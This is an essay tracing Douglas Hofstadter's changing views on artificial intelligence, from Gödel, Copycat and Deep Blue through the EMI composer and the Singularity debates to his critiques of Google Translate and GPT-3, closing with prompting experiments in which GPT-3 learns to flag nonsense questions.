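# Douglas Hofstadter's changing views on artificial intelligence, from doubt to alarm

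## What Hofstadter thought machines could and could not do, 1979 to 1997

Douglas Hofstadter is an American cognitive scientist at Indiana University, best known for *Gödel, Escher, Bach: An Eternal Golden Braid* (1979), a book about mathematics, art, music and minds that won a Pulitzer Prize. He has spent most of his career studying how people form concepts and notice analogies, often by building small computer models. For decades he held that machines could think in principle but would not rival people for a very long time, and then in 2023 he said he was terrified that they soon would.

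The story of Hofstadter's shift from doubt to alarm combines four questions, and his answers to them changed at different times: whether a machine could have a mind at all, how soon one might exist, whether the systems of the day already think or have any consciousness, and whether the arrival of machine minds would be good. In 1979 Hofstadter thought machine minds were possible but very distant, and that no program then running had one. He hardly considered whether they would be welcome because, as he later told his former doctoral student Melanie Mitchell, the whole thing had seemed too remote to be dangerous.

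### Gödel's sentence and the strange loop

Hofstadter's theory of mind starts from a theorem in logic that he first read about at 14 or 15. Early in the twentieth century, Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead tried to derive all of mathematics from logic in *Principia Mathematica*. Russell had already found a paradox about the set of all sets that do not contain themselves (does it contain itself?). He blamed self-reference, so he wrote rules into the system to keep it out. In 1931 the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel showed that the system allowed self-reference despite these rules.

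Gödel first gave every sign in the system a number. Every formula then became a number too, and so did every proof, since a proof is a list of formulas. Hofstadter's book uses its own version of this code, which a December 1979 review in The New York Review of Books explains. The sign "S" (for "the next number after") becomes 123 and "0" becomes 666, so "S0", which stands for one, becomes 123,666.

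Mechanical rules decide what counts as a proof, so "formula number n has a proof" is an arithmetical property of n, like "n is prime" but much more complicated. The system is about numbers, so it can express this property, and therefore facts about its own formulas.

What remains is to build a formula about itself. A formula can't simply contain its own code number, because the code always comes out larger than any number written inside the formula. Gödel went round the obstacle. Take a formula U with a blank in it, which means: "write the number x into the blank of formula number x, and the result has no proof." U has a code number of its own, u. Write u into U's blank. The result, usually called G, means that a certain formula has no proof, and that formula is G. In symbols,

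G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝),

where ⌜G⌝ is G's code number and Prov(n) means that formula n has a proof. If the system proved G, G would be false, and the system would have proved a falsehood. Assuming that it proves none, G has no proof, which is just what G means. So G is true and unprovable.

Hofstadter cared more about the method than about the limits of mathematics, which is the lesson most people take from this. G can be read as a statement about numbers or as a statement about G itself. Nobody designed the system to carry the second reading, and Russell had worked hard to prevent it. In *Doug Hofstadter*, a 2023 podcast interview, Hofstadter told Amy Jo Kim that this had reminded him of a brain, which at one level is a lot of molecules doing chemistry and at another perceives the world and builds a model of the creature it belongs to. He calls a system that comes to represent itself in this way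 a strange loop, and he takes the loop to be the basis of what a person means by "I".

The reviewer admired the exposition of Gödel but doubted the rest, calling the correspondences between proof, cell and mind "rough and metaphorical". That criticism seems right but incomplete. Nobody supposes that arithmetic has an inner life, so self-reference of Gödel's kind can't be enough for an "I". But the analogy does give an example of something that looks impossible at first, a whole that refers to itself even though it is made of meaningless parts moved by fixed rules.

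### Where meaning comes from

A skeptic can still object that the parts stay meaningless however cleverly somebody arranges them. Hofstadter had met this problem in the mid-1960s, when he wrote a program that took random paths through a network of grammar rules and filled the slots with random words. Some of the sentences were long and funny, and a few came close to making sense. He told Kim that he wondered for a long time how the program's sentences differed from his own.

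Hofstadter answered that the program's words did not track anything in the world. On his account, a symbol has meaning when its use systematically parallels something in the world over a long time. This explains why the random sentences were empty without relying on anything that only brains could have. It also makes meaning a matter of degree, and Hofstadter never specified how much tracking is enough. The 1979 reviewer complained of a related gap. Hofstadter finds parallels everywhere in the book, including one between the initials of the characters Achilles, Tortoise and Crab and three of the bases of DNA, but he offers no theory of which parallels are meaningful and which are puns.

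Hofstadter rejected the philosopher J. R. Lucas's argument that Gödel's theorem shows minds are not machines. Lucas had claimed that a person can see that a formal system's Gödel sentence is true, while a machine that embodies the system can't prove it. Hofstadter replied that people have the same limitation. No single recipe produces the Gödel sentence for every more complicated system, and at some point people can't work it out either.

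John Searle argued that a computer shuffles symbols without understanding any of them, and Hubert Dreyfus argued that human skill rests on bodily know-how that rules can't capture. Hofstadter told Mitchell that such people had been "the enemy". He said they had failed to see that a brain is "a hunk of matter that obeys physical law", so a computer could in theory simulate it down to the neurons. Searle's answer to this argument is that a simulated storm gets nobody wet. Whether that answer succeeds depends on whether thinking is more like a storm or more like a calculation, since a simulated sum is still a sum. If meaning consists in tracking the world, which Searle would deny, then a simulated brain connected to the world has it, and Hofstadter's side is right.

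### Letter strings and Copycat

Believing that machines can think in principle means little without some idea of what thinking consists of. Hofstadter thought it consists largely of seeing one situation as "the same" as another, and he studied this with tiny puzzles. In one, abc changes to abd, and the solver has to decide what xyz changes to.

Most people describe the first change as "replace the rightmost letter by its successor", and then find that z has no successor. A literal answer is xyd, because the last letter became a d. An even more literal answer is to leave xyz alone, because it contains no c. In *The Copycat Project*, a chapter from the mid-1990s, Hofstadter and Mitchell call such answers to a similar puzzle "smart-alecky", meaning that they are legal but hardly anybody likes them, including the people who offer them.

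Hofstadter prizes the answer wyz. The string abc starts the alphabet and xyz ends it, so a corresponds to z and, in reverse order, c corresponds to x. With right and left swapped, the alphabet also runs backward, and "successor" becomes "predecessor". The x therefore changes to w. This answer replaces three ideas together with their opposites, so the change to xyz exactly mirrors the change to abc.

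Copycat, the program Hofstadter and Mitchell built to solve analogies between letter strings, has three main parts. A network of about 60 concepts serves as long-term memory, and the length of each link represents how far apart two concepts currently are. A workspace holds the letter strings and the groupings and correspondences the program has built so far. A pool holds small routines, called codelets, that act on the workspace when they run. The program picks codelets at random, weighted by urgency, so it explores many interpretations at once and spends more effort on the promising ones.

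The program can reach wyz through its concept network, where the concept "opposite" labels both the link between left and right and the link between successor and predecessor. When something in the puzzle activates "opposite", both links shrink, so one reversal makes the next easier. A quantity called temperature controls how random the program's choices are. It is high while the workspace is disordered and falls as a coherent reading takes shape.

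The temperature at the end of a run is also a rough measure of how good the answer is by the program's own standards, with lower temperatures indicating better answers. Mitchell and Hofstadter (1990), in *The Right Concept at the Right Time*, ran Copycat about 650 times on another puzzle: if abc changes to abd, what does mrrjjj change to? The most common answer was mrrkkk, with an average final temperature of 42. But the groups in mrrjjj have lengths one, two and three, a sequence that parallels abc, and lengthening the last group gives mrrjjjj. Copycat found this more elegant answer less often, but when it did, the final temperature averaged 14. The answer it reached most often was therefore not the one it rated best, much as happens with people.

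This is a real achievement on a very small stage. Mitchell's later survey, *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), is frank about the limits: the authors built the concepts by hand, the program learned no new ones, it received both situations ready-made instead of recalling a relevant one from memory, and its tuning was "somewhat ad hoc". If this much design went into a few letters of the alphabet, one can see why its designer thought human-level machines were a long way off. (Whether later language models can do these puzzles is a matter for the 2020s.)

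### The predictions of 1979

The forecasts in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* rest on the same view of intelligence. The book already contained a sketch of a program for Bongard problems, puzzles in which the solver must find what six drawings on the left share and six on the right lack. Hofstadter wrote that skill at such puzzles lies "very close to the core of 'pure' intelligence". In *Bongard Problems*, Hodges (2026) reconstructs the program's design. The program would describe each drawing, compare the descriptions, and replace an idea that almost fitted with a closely related one. Copycat's architecture grew out of this sketch.

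Near the end of the book he set out ten "Questions and Speculations" about AI, warning that they were personal opinions and might change. He thought a program would eventually write beautiful music, but not soon. He argued that music is a language of emotions, and that a program would need emotions as complex as ours to write anything beautiful. Until then, he expected shallow imitations of existing styles. He found it grotesque to suggest that a cheap mass-produced box might soon turn out new pieces worthy of Chopin or Bach. In his view, a program that could do that would have to make its own way through the world and feel what happened to it.

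Hofstadter predicted that no program that only played chess would be able to beat everyone. Any programs that could "will be programs of general intelligence", he wrote, and as moody as people. Such a program, asked for a game, might reply that it was bored with chess and suggest talking about poetry. He thought that playing at that level required the ability to step back and survey the whole situation, and that a program with that ability would not limit itself to chess.

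Hofstadter also speculated that emotions would arise from a program's overall organisation, without a programmer writing them in directly, and that a thinking machine might be slow at arithmetic, as people are, even though its hardware was fast. These speculations share the idea that a machine could not have one of the highest human abilities, such as chess or music, without the others, because each draws on the whole mind. He said he did not know whether programs would become superintelligent.

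Hofstadter had a specific reason to doubt that programs would master chess. By Mitchell's account, he had befriended Eliot Hearst, a psychology professor and strong player who had written about how experts differ from programs. Experiments showed that masters recognise a position as a kind that calls for a certain kind of plan, whereas programs tried out enormous numbers of moves and countermoves. Hearst concluded that programs would never reach the top without the power to recognise abstract patterns. This was reasonable in the mid-1970s, when the best programs played like good amateurs. It is easier to see now that the experiments showed how people play chess well but did not rule out other ways of doing so.

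### Deep Blue

Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, relied mostly on speed. In February 1996 it won the opening game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but Kasparov won the match. In May 1997 it beat him over six games. According to the 2013 profile in *The Atlantic*, excerpted in The Dish's *An Architect of A.I* (2013), the machine could evaluate up to 330 million positions a second, while Kasparov could consider only a few dozen before having to choose a move.

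Deep Blue had no general intelligence. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written between Deep Blue's 1996 and 1997 matches against Kasparov, the computer scientist Ernest Davis pointed out that the machine could not have said whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one, or what checkmate is. Davis judged Hofstadter's 1979 prediction "thoroughly disproved" even before Kasparov lost a match. Yet he thought Hofstadter "profoundly right" on the deeper point, because Kasparov had won in 1996 by stepping outside the game, working out where the machine was weak, and steering play there. Kasparov's loss in 1997 took away that example. Davis had allowed for this possibility, and maintained that a reasoner able to abstract would still be far more creative and adaptable than one that could not, which may well be true but is no longer a claim about chess.

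Hofstadter publicly changed his mind about chess after the opening game of Kasparov's 1996 match against Deep Blue. He told a reporter, "My God, I used to think chess required thought", and said he now realised it didn't. Kasparov might be a deep thinker, he said, but chess could be played without deep thinking, just as an aircraft flies without flapping its wings. He later wrote that Deep Blue had shown chess to be "more mechanical than we had realized", and compared losing to computers at chess with losing to them at calculating digits of π, which nobody had felt as a blow to human dignity.

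As a statement about chess, the correction looks fair, rather than a way of keeping the theory safe from evidence. Hofstadter had made a definite prediction, it failed, and he said so; in 2014 he called himself "dead wrong". He also didn't deny that the machine really played chess. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had edited a book with him, was scathing about people who did. Bioethics Today's *Gary Kasparov and other protein machines* quotes Dennett, ten years after the match, dismissing as "caviling" the excuse that machines don't play chess the way human beings do. Hofstadter comes closer to that excuse in the *Atlantic* profile, where he asks, "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" But his complaint there is that the victory taught nobody how Kasparov understands a chessboard, which is fair from someone who went into AI to learn about minds.

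The word "mechanical" is harder to defend. In *The Implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov* (1997), the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who in 1957 had predicted a computer champion within ten years, and the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan disputed the idea that raw search had won the match. They credited most of the machine's improvement to chess knowledge: a huge store of openings, better evaluation of positions, and, perhaps most important, an ability to notice patterns of pieces that distinguish kinds of position and to weigh features differently in each. This is much of what Hearst had said programs lacked. If Simon and Seirawan are right, the match showed that chess needs less thought than Hofstadter had believed, which was the only lesson he drew, and also that a program can do some of the recognising without being anything like a mind.

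The form of the reply is also a problem, because if every skill a machine masters is then judged never to have needed thought, no machine could ever count against the view that real thought needs something richer. Hofstadter avoids this problem because he had named his other test, music, in advance and stuck to it. But he had argued about music much as he had about chess, inferring what any machine would need from how people do it, and Deep Blue had just shown that this inference can fail badly. In the same 1996 interview he again distinguished the two, saying that chess was cerebral but lacked the emotional depth of music and literature, and that if a computer ever produced either at an artistic level, he would feel that this was "a terrible thing".

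## Early fears and doubts about the Singularity, 1995 to 2014

### A program that imitated Chopin

When Hofstadter gave that interview, he already knew of a program that came uncomfortably close. In *Sounds Like Bach*, an essay written about 25 years after his 1979 predictions, he recalls that in the spring of 1995 he came across a book by David Cope, who taught music at the University of California, Santa Cruz. The book contained a mazurka in the style of Chopin, composed by Cope's program Experiments in Musical Intelligence (EMI, also known as Emmy).

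Hofstadter went straight to his piano. In a fuller account, he adds that he knew all 50 or 60 of Chopin's mazurkas, so he felt certain nobody could fool him. The piece had a few glitches, but it sounded nostalgic and slightly Polish, and it didn't seem plagiarised. He would not have doubted its expressiveness if somebody had told him a person wrote it. He could not see how emotional music could come from a program that had never heard a note or had a feeling.

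EMI takes several pieces by one composer, chops them up and reassembles the fragments into a new piece. Two constraints keep the result coherent. Each voice has to flow from note to note much as the voices do in the originals, and each fragment should sit roughly where similar fragments sat in the old pieces, so that a closing phrase, for example, doesn't turn up at the start. Hofstadter compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, where each piece must fit its neighbours' edges and also make sense in the picture. He thought that neither constraint would be very impressive alone but that together they were powerful.

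The design did not strike Hofstadter as new or even promising, and he admits he would have paid it little attention if he had only read about it. It bothered him that such a simple mechanism could produce music that moved him.

Hofstadter began lecturing about EMI around the United States and Canada, and he turned the lectures into a guessing game. At the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York, the audience heard two mazurkas, one by Chopin and one by EMI, and voted on which was which. Hofstadter says nearly all the composition and theory faculty got it backwards, while Mitchell, retelling the story, writes "many". A student who had also voted wrongly wrote to him that the answer drew a collective gasp, followed by a sort of "delighted horror".

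This vote is weaker evidence than it must have seemed to those present, because it involved only one pair of pieces. The faculty members also had similar training and heard the same two performances, so their shared error is closer to one observation than to dozens. The Chopin was a little-known piece, and we can't tell from the vote how many poor mazurkas EMI produced for every good one. Still, the vote shows that trained musicians can't always tell a human composer from a program over a few minutes of music. Listeners who heard no difference should have split about evenly, but these listeners heard one and mistook which piece was Chopin's. One of them wrote afterwards that the real Chopin had grace and charm but lacked "true-Chopin" invention, and that EMI's piece was "clearly the genuine Chopin".

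Audiences did better with Bach. Usually about two thirds of them picked out the genuine piece. Suppose that each listener either hears the difference or guesses between two options, and let k be the share who hear it. Then

k + (1 − k)/2 = 2/3,

so k = 1/3. On this simple model only a third of the audience could really tell, and half of the rest guessed right by luck. (The actual votes involved a handful of short pieces, and people can be confidently wrong, as at Eastman, so this is a rough guide at best.)

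In his gloomier moods, Hofstadter thought EMI suggested that either Chopin, music, or the human mind was a lot shallower than he had believed. The last possibility would be "the ultimate affront to human dignity", because it would mean that a few chips could bypass the brain's 100 billion neurons and produce great art without having lived or suffered.

That list omits a fourth possibility, that the depth in EMI's music came from Chopin. The program composed new mazurkas from fragments of his scores, which already contained whatever he had felt and worked out. Its success showed that a style can survive being cut up and rearranged, which is surprising but far short of inventing the style. This makes Hofstadter's third conclusion somewhat less troubling, though I doubt it would have comforted him much. He had expected programs to produce shallow imitations and was surprised that a conservatory's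 faculty mistook one for real Chopin.

### Spiritual robots at Stanford

Hofstadter was surprised that hardly anyone at his lectures seemed threatened. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec made a far larger claim than Cope ever had. Each published a book cheerfully predicting that machines would overtake people within the coming century, in feeling and creativity as well as in intellect. Both relied on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. "The Singularity" became the name for the predicted turning point after which change becomes too fast to foresee.

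Hofstadter organised a symposium on these ideas at Indiana University in 1999 and another, titled "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?", at Stanford on 1 April 2000. The computing pioneer Engelbart (2000) forwarded the Stanford announcement to a mailing list in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*. In the announcement, the organisers wrote that the two books were "not the works of crackpots" and had won favourable reviews in leading newspapers, yet described scenarios that were "surrealistic, science-fiction-like, and often shocking". They wanted a serious discussion of these scenarios.

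Hofstadter also had a personal reason for arranging the day. According to The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, an eyewitness report, he told a crowd of 700 or 800 that his purposes were selfish, because he was looking for a theory that would make sense of it all. Afterwards he told the reporter he had heard nothing new that brought him closer to one.

The main speakers were Kurzweil, Moravec, Sun Microsystems' chief scientist Bill Joy, and John Holland, who invented genetic algorithms (programs that improve by a kind of artificial evolution). Hofstadter moderated. The panel also included Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine, the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, the radio astronomer Frank Drake, and John Koza, who had extended Holland's approach to evolving whole programs.

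The speakers disagreed about how soon machines might match people. Kurzweil based his argument on the exponential growth of computing speed and suggested that software followed something like Moore's law too. When Holland asked him why, he mentioned only better tools for writing programs. This was a weak answer, since such tools help people write programs they already know how to write, and nobody knew how to write a program that could match human intelligence.

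Moravec had a more concrete route in mind, in which each generation of useful robots would pay for the next. He estimated that a computer running a billion instructions a second was about equal to a guppy. He expected household robots with the abilities of a lizard, running fixed programs, to arrive by about 2010, and mouse-like robots that could learn from good and bad results to follow perhaps a decade later. A third generation would rehearse its actions in a simulated world, and a fourth would reason abstractly. He thought the whole sequence might take 30 or 40 years.

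Holland did not believe either of them. He compared machine intelligence to fusion power, on which governments had spent billions over five decades without getting very far because the theory wasn't good enough, and he thought people understood intelligence even less. Koza was doubtful because, in his experiments, evolving a program to do roughly what a brain does in one second took about 10¹⁵ operations, or months on an ordinary computer. Kurzweil had a good reply, which was that a program has to be evolved only once because anybody can copy it. Holland's objection was stronger at the time, but large language models have since weakened it by acquiring many human abilities through training, without the theory he thought had to come first.

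Joy feared that a few malicious or deranged people would soon be able to engineer lethal germs at home, and he wanted humanity to give up the most dangerous lines of research. One listener recalled that he put the chance of human extinction at 30 to 50 percent. Moravec answered that nobody could stop such research, because it needed no rare materials and every small improvement gave somebody a commercial advantage. He expected defences to evolve alongside the threats, as immune systems had.

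Kelly answered "no way" to the title question of The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* He argued that new species rarely replace old ones, because finding a new niche is easier than taking over an occupied one, so most artificial minds would be alien to ours. A calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, and nobody feels threatened by it. Hofstadter had said much the same about the digits of π. But the argument works for calculators because hardly anybody's sense of worth depends on long division. EMI had upset Hofstadter because it composed music, and his sense of worth did depend on music.

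Hofstadter told the audience that he had deliberately picked speakers who already assumed, deep down, that machines might come to have minds, so that the day would not turn into another debate over whether they could. Members of the audience later disagreed about whom he had left out. One complained that he had excluded opponents of technology, leaving Joy to represent that whole side. Another replied that the missing people were those who think intelligence requires a biological brain, which is quite different from thinking technology is bad. The second account fits Hofstadter's stated purpose better. His choice was reasonable for a discussion of consequences, but it meant that no speaker was committed to opposing the premise that a mind is a pattern that can run on other hardware.

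Ellen Ullman, a programmer and writer, covered the symposium at length in "Programming the Post-Human", an article in *Harper's* in October 2002. Mars Hill Audio's *imagining our selves in the image of our devices*, which discusses her article, attacks the reasoning behind the robot forecasts, which reduces the person to the body, then to the brain, then to information that can supposedly survive without a body. Hofstadter, who had long rejected Searle's case against machine minds, accepted most of these reductions.

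### Doubting the forecast and disliking it

Writing about EMI in 2002, Hofstadter described a faith that explains how he could be both skeptical and afraid. He believed that real artificial intelligence would arrive only when new hardware was as complex as a brain and had the same general kind of mental architecture, and he did not expect it from anything "far simpler, architecturally speaking, than a human brain". If he was right, machine minds were a long way off and would not demean human ones when they came. If he was wrong, they might come sooner and demean human minds after all, and EMI was the first serious sign that he might be.

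Hofstadter set out his reservations about forecasts of the Singularity in "Moore's Law, Artificial Evolution, and the Fate of Humanity", an essay in *Perspectives on Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2005). *Is the singularity near?*, a post on the blog Science and Reason, called him one of the "less hostile" skeptics, which seems fair, since he kept joining discussions of the idea with people who believed it.

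He did so again on 13 May 2006, at a free one-day event at Stanford. The Singularity Institute's *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* (2006) had advertised it as an examination of what superintelligence would mean. Kurzweil gave the keynote and Hofstadter spoke next. The *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* gives the title of Hofstadter's talk as "Trying to muse rationally about the Singularity scenario".

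Psybertron Asks' *Ribo, Ribit, Robot, Rabbit, Reboot* summarises a recording of Hofstadter's reply to Kurzweil. He doubted the short timescales, the promise of immortality and the "hockey-stick" graphs, which run almost flat for a long time and then shoot upward. He thought such things cost the forecasters credibility. (There is a mathematical reason to be wary of the graphs. An exponential curve has no bend of its own, and the place where it seems to turn upward depends on how one scales the axes.)

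Yet he also worried that mainstream scientists were ignoring the central ideas when they should have been looking for serious arguments against them. Science and Reason, whose author was in the audience, describes the need for much more rigorous discussion as his best point. A skeptic would normally be happy to see a bad idea ignored, so Hofstadter's request makes sense only if he thought the forecast had some real chance of being right.

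In an interview with *American Scientist* from this period, Hofstadter said that Kurzweil and Moravec had mixed "ideas that are solid and good with ideas that are crazy", so thoroughly that he found it very hard to separate them. When Kelly asked why his new book on the self, *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), left out the Singularity, Hofstadter replied that the subject rather disgusted him and that he was writing for people alive now. Artificial intelligence at that level did not seem likely to him soon.

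He was blunter in September 2007, in *An Interview with Douglas R. Hofstadter, following ''I am a Strange Loop''* (Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder, 2008). When the interviewers asked whether slow progress in AI had disappointed him, he said not at all. He would have been "extremely upset" if the field had come anywhere near human intelligence, because he would have feared that human minds were not deep. He supposed that AI would get there eventually, and he did not want to be around when it did.

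Much of that conversation was about Kurzweil's plan for uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer. Swarms of microscopic robots would travel through the brain's blood vessels and record how its cells connect, and a fast computer would run the result. Hofstadter pointed out that this would bypass cognitive science, since nobody would need to understand a mind to copy one. He did not say it was impossible, and his own theory treats a soul as a pattern that can exist in more than one medium. But he argued that a soul would go mad without a complicated world and other souls to live among, and he knew that Kurzweil planned to supply those in software too. He said such a world would be "the end of humanity as we know it". He thought it was "centuries, at least" away, but added that he didn't really know.

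Hofstadter suggested that Kurzweil's fear of death had clouded his judgement. Hofstadter's own wishes may have clouded his. He told his interviewers that he would hate to think that rigid machines could capture the depth of the people he admired, and then forecast that they wouldn't for centuries. He did have evidence, including the comic inflexibility of the programs that he and his students built. But he treated the failures of one approach to building a mind as evidence of how hard it would be by any approach. He had made a similar mistake about chess. To his credit, he took EMI seriously even though it threatened what he wanted to believe.

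When msg (2008) shared *An Interview with Douglas R. Hofstadter* on the forum Hacker News, one commenter made a different complaint, that Hofstadter, a vegetarian on moral grounds, extended his sympathy to animals but not to machines that might be conscious. I think this is slightly off, because he had told the interviewers that there is no sharp line between simulating a soul and having one, so a sufficiently detailed machine mind would count on his own theory. It is still fair to ask why a world full of such minds should be so repugnant. He mostly answered that it would be too alien for him, which is a reason for him to dislike it but a weak reason to think it bad.

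### Terrified at Google

In May 2014 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a leader of Google's work on machine intelligence, arranged for about 20 of the company's AI engineers to meet Hofstadter. Mitchell, who was there, describes the meeting in her book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019). After several of the engineers said that *Gödel, Escher, Bach* had drawn them into the field, Hofstadter told them that he was terrified.

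Mitchell notes that her longer quotations from Hofstadter come from her interview with him after the meeting, and that they accurately capture the content and tone of what he told the group. They are good evidence of what he thought, but not a transcript of what he said at the meeting.

Hofstadter went back over chess and music. He said that he would have staked his life on his 1979 speculation about music, and that EMI was "threatening to destroy what I most cherished about humanity". He then turned to Google, which had embraced Kurzweil's vision. He was still very skeptical of the Singularity, but he had begun to consider that "maybe they're right", and that people would notice nothing until computers had suddenly become smarter than they were and humans were relics. He did not want his children to be "left in the dust", and he was horrified that people were rushing ahead.

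The engineers seemed mystified. Several predicted human-level AI within 30 years and saw nothing frightening in it. Mitchell was also puzzled, because she didn't then expect human-level AI within a century.

According to Mitchell, Hofstadter was afraid that intelligence, creativity and perhaps consciousness would turn out to be too easy to produce, a mere "bag of tricks", not that AI would become too smart, too malicious or even too useful. His fear differs from Joy's fear of extinction and from the fear that people will lose control of machines with goals of their own. Even a harmless, obedient program could make Hofstadter's fear come true just by writing mazurkas as good as Chopin's.

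Mitchell's reading matches what Hofstadter wrote about EMI almost word for word, but it does not cover everything he told her. A machine that was as intricate as a brain, had a rich inner life and outdid people at everything would not diminish the human mind, because nothing about it would be simple. It would still leave Hofstadter's children far behind. He seems to have had two fears. EMI made him afraid of finding out that people are shallow, and Kurzweil made him afraid that they would become irrelevant.

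Hofstadter had expressed his fears publicly well before 2023. He had described his distress over EMI in print and in lectures across North America, held a symposium in front of hundreds of people, and told interviewers in 2007 that the whole scenario gave him the creeps. The Google remarks were in a popular book by 2019. The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* (2023) that Hofstadter's statements that year amplified what he had been saying in private since at least 2014, and that his published articles had not conveyed how worried he was. This overstates how much he had kept his feelings private.

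Branwen's claim about timing is better supported. In 2007 Hofstadter's offhand public estimate was centuries, but in the remarks Mitchell recorded he allowed that the forecasters might be right and everyone else might be caught off guard. He later said something similar in public. After AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat leading players at the board game Go, he explained in Quartz's *Q&A* that he used to picture machine ability as a curve that levels out just below human ability. He had since started to wonder whether it would pass that level and keep rising, as it had in chess.

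## His case against neural networks, 2018 to 2022

Hofstadter grew more worried about where machines were heading, but his opinion of existing ones did not improve. In *The Shallowness of Google Translate*, a January 2018 essay for *The Atlantic*, Hofstadter (2018) tested a translation program that Google had recently rebuilt around neural networks. Neural networks are programs made of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections.

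### A couple's two cars

Hofstadter began with a short remark about a household where everything comes in pairs: his car and her car, his towels and her towels, his library and hers. The remark is hard to translate into French because French possessives agree with the thing owned, not the owner, so "his car" and "her car" both become *sa voiture*. A good translator notices this and keeps the contrast by adding phrases such as *à lui* (his) and *à elle* (hers).

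Google Translate wrote "sa voiture et sa voiture", which doesn't show whose car is whose, and it lost the same distinction with the towels. It also turned "hers" into a plural, *les siennes*, although the woman has only one library. The blog post *Douglas Hofstadter on the limitations of machine translation* (2018) quotes Hofstadter's guess that the final "s" of "hers" caused this error.

He concluded that the program processed strings of words without understanding the situations they described. "It doesn't even know that words stand for things," he wrote. When he translates, he first lets the text bring scenes and memories to mind, and only then looks for words in the other language.

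A friend asked whether a database a million or a billion times bigger would solve the problem. Hofstadter thought not, because understanding means having ideas, and more data would not supply any. He didn't think neural networks helped either, because their statistics related words only to other words, and nobody was trying to build internal structures that could count as ideas or memories. He still held that a machine could understand language in principle, but he believed, or at least fervently hoped, that this was "extremely far away".

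The French test is a good one, because anybody who pictured the couple would avoid the mistake. The argument about what engineers were trying to build is much weaker. It is also an odd one for Hofstadter to make, because he had stressed in his account of Gödel's theorem that a system can acquire a meaning nobody intended. By that reasoning, training might give a network ideas even though no engineer set out to do so.

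The linguistics blog post *Don't blame Google Translate* objected instead that Hofstadter was criticising the program for translating less well than he did. That was a high standard, since he had once spent a year turning Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* into English verse. But programs improved quickly, and by 2022 Hofstadter himself was listing the split-second translation of "complex, highly idiomatic passages" among the achievements of neural networks. The improvement came partly from bigger databases and partly from better designs.

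### Nine questions for GPT-3

Hofstadter's essay *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, published in *The Economist* in June 2022, opens with a list of advances in AI, including protein folding, self-driving cars and new music in the styles of famous composers. He wrote that he had "never expected (or wished)" to see any of it in his lifetime. Some cognitive scientists were now suggesting that artificial consciousness was close. Hofstadter disagreed, even though he believed that minds emerge from trillions of tiny computations.

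His example was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model trained to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text. He and a colleague, David Bender, had asked it absurd questions, and the essay prints nine of them with the replies. One was "What do fried eggs (sunny side up) eat for breakfast?" The reply was that they "typically eat toast and fruit". Another was "When was Egypt transported for the second time across the Golden Gate Bridge?" The reply was October 13, 2017. According to a third reply, a violin would break into four parts if somebody dropped a jelly bean on it.

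Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless". He meant that GPT-3 didn't know what it was talking about and didn't know that it didn't know. A person asked the question about Egypt might not understand it, but would at least notice that something was wrong.

He thought most users missed this hollowness because they asked questions whose answers were already in public text. His *Atlantic* essay had described a similar illusion, the Eliza effect, named after a 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist. Eliza only rearranged phrases, yet many of its users felt it understood them.

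In his *Economist* essay, Hofstadter argued that GPT-3 had no concepts, only a huge amount of absorbed text. He thought networks that combined language with sight, hearing and physical action might eventually form flexible concepts and recognise an absurd question. Even then, he argued, they would not be conscious, because a conscious system must know its own habits, strengths and weaknesses as well as people know theirs. This self-knowledge is his strange loop again, and he thought it was "at least decades away".

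The nine exchanges are evidence only about concepts. The claim about consciousness rests on Hofstadter's theory of the self, and a program could reject every silly question without meeting that theory's conditions. He was also unsure of his timing, warning that his record of prediction "isn't particularly impressive" and asking readers not to hold him to the estimate, because the world was changing faster than he had ever expected. In 2007 he had put Kurzweil's world of uploaded minds centuries away. The two forecasts are about different things, but he was clearly less confident by then that he had plenty of time.

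(One of the nine questions is not quite nonsense. It asks for the world record for walking across the English Channel, and in 2015 a Sudanese refugee walked nearly the whole length of the Channel Tunnel. GPT-3's answer, 18 hours and 33 minutes, still seems to have been an invention.)

### Telling GPT-3 that it could object

GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, and in most written quizzes an answer follows each question. So it might have given a date for Egypt's trip across the bridge even if it could tell, in some sense, that the trip was absurd.

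A writer using the name rictic tested this soon after the essay appeared. The writer first told GPT-3 to answer questions about real events and to reply "yo be real" to nonsense. A coin toss decided whether each question would be real or absurd. By rictic's account, GPT-3 reliably separated Hofstadter and Bender's questions from sensible ones on the first and only attempt.

The instruction came from an earlier experiment. In *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, a blogger gave GPT-3 a similar instruction with several worked examples, then asked it 15 nonsense questions and 36 sensible ones. It correctly classified 14 of the nonsense questions and 29 of the sensible ones. It rejected a question about how many kidneys a pencil has, but answered "two" when asked about a cow. The only nonsense question it missed was how to calculate the volume of a square, which people also get wrong.

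GPT-3 wrongly rejected some sensible questions as nonsense, which suggests that it relied partly on surface resemblance. It rejected a question about where people learn to play the piano, after one of the examples of nonsense had been about where rocks learn to play it. It also rejected a question about how a hard drive works. The blogger noticed that both examples beginning with "how" had been nonsense, added two sensible ones, and got a proper answer.

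People who tried rictic's instruction got mixed results. In one run, GPT-3 labeled a question about President Harding's great-grandparents as nonsense. Somebody else tried much the same questions, generating 20 candidate answers to each and keeping the most probable. These answers often sensibly stated that there was no record of what the question asked about.

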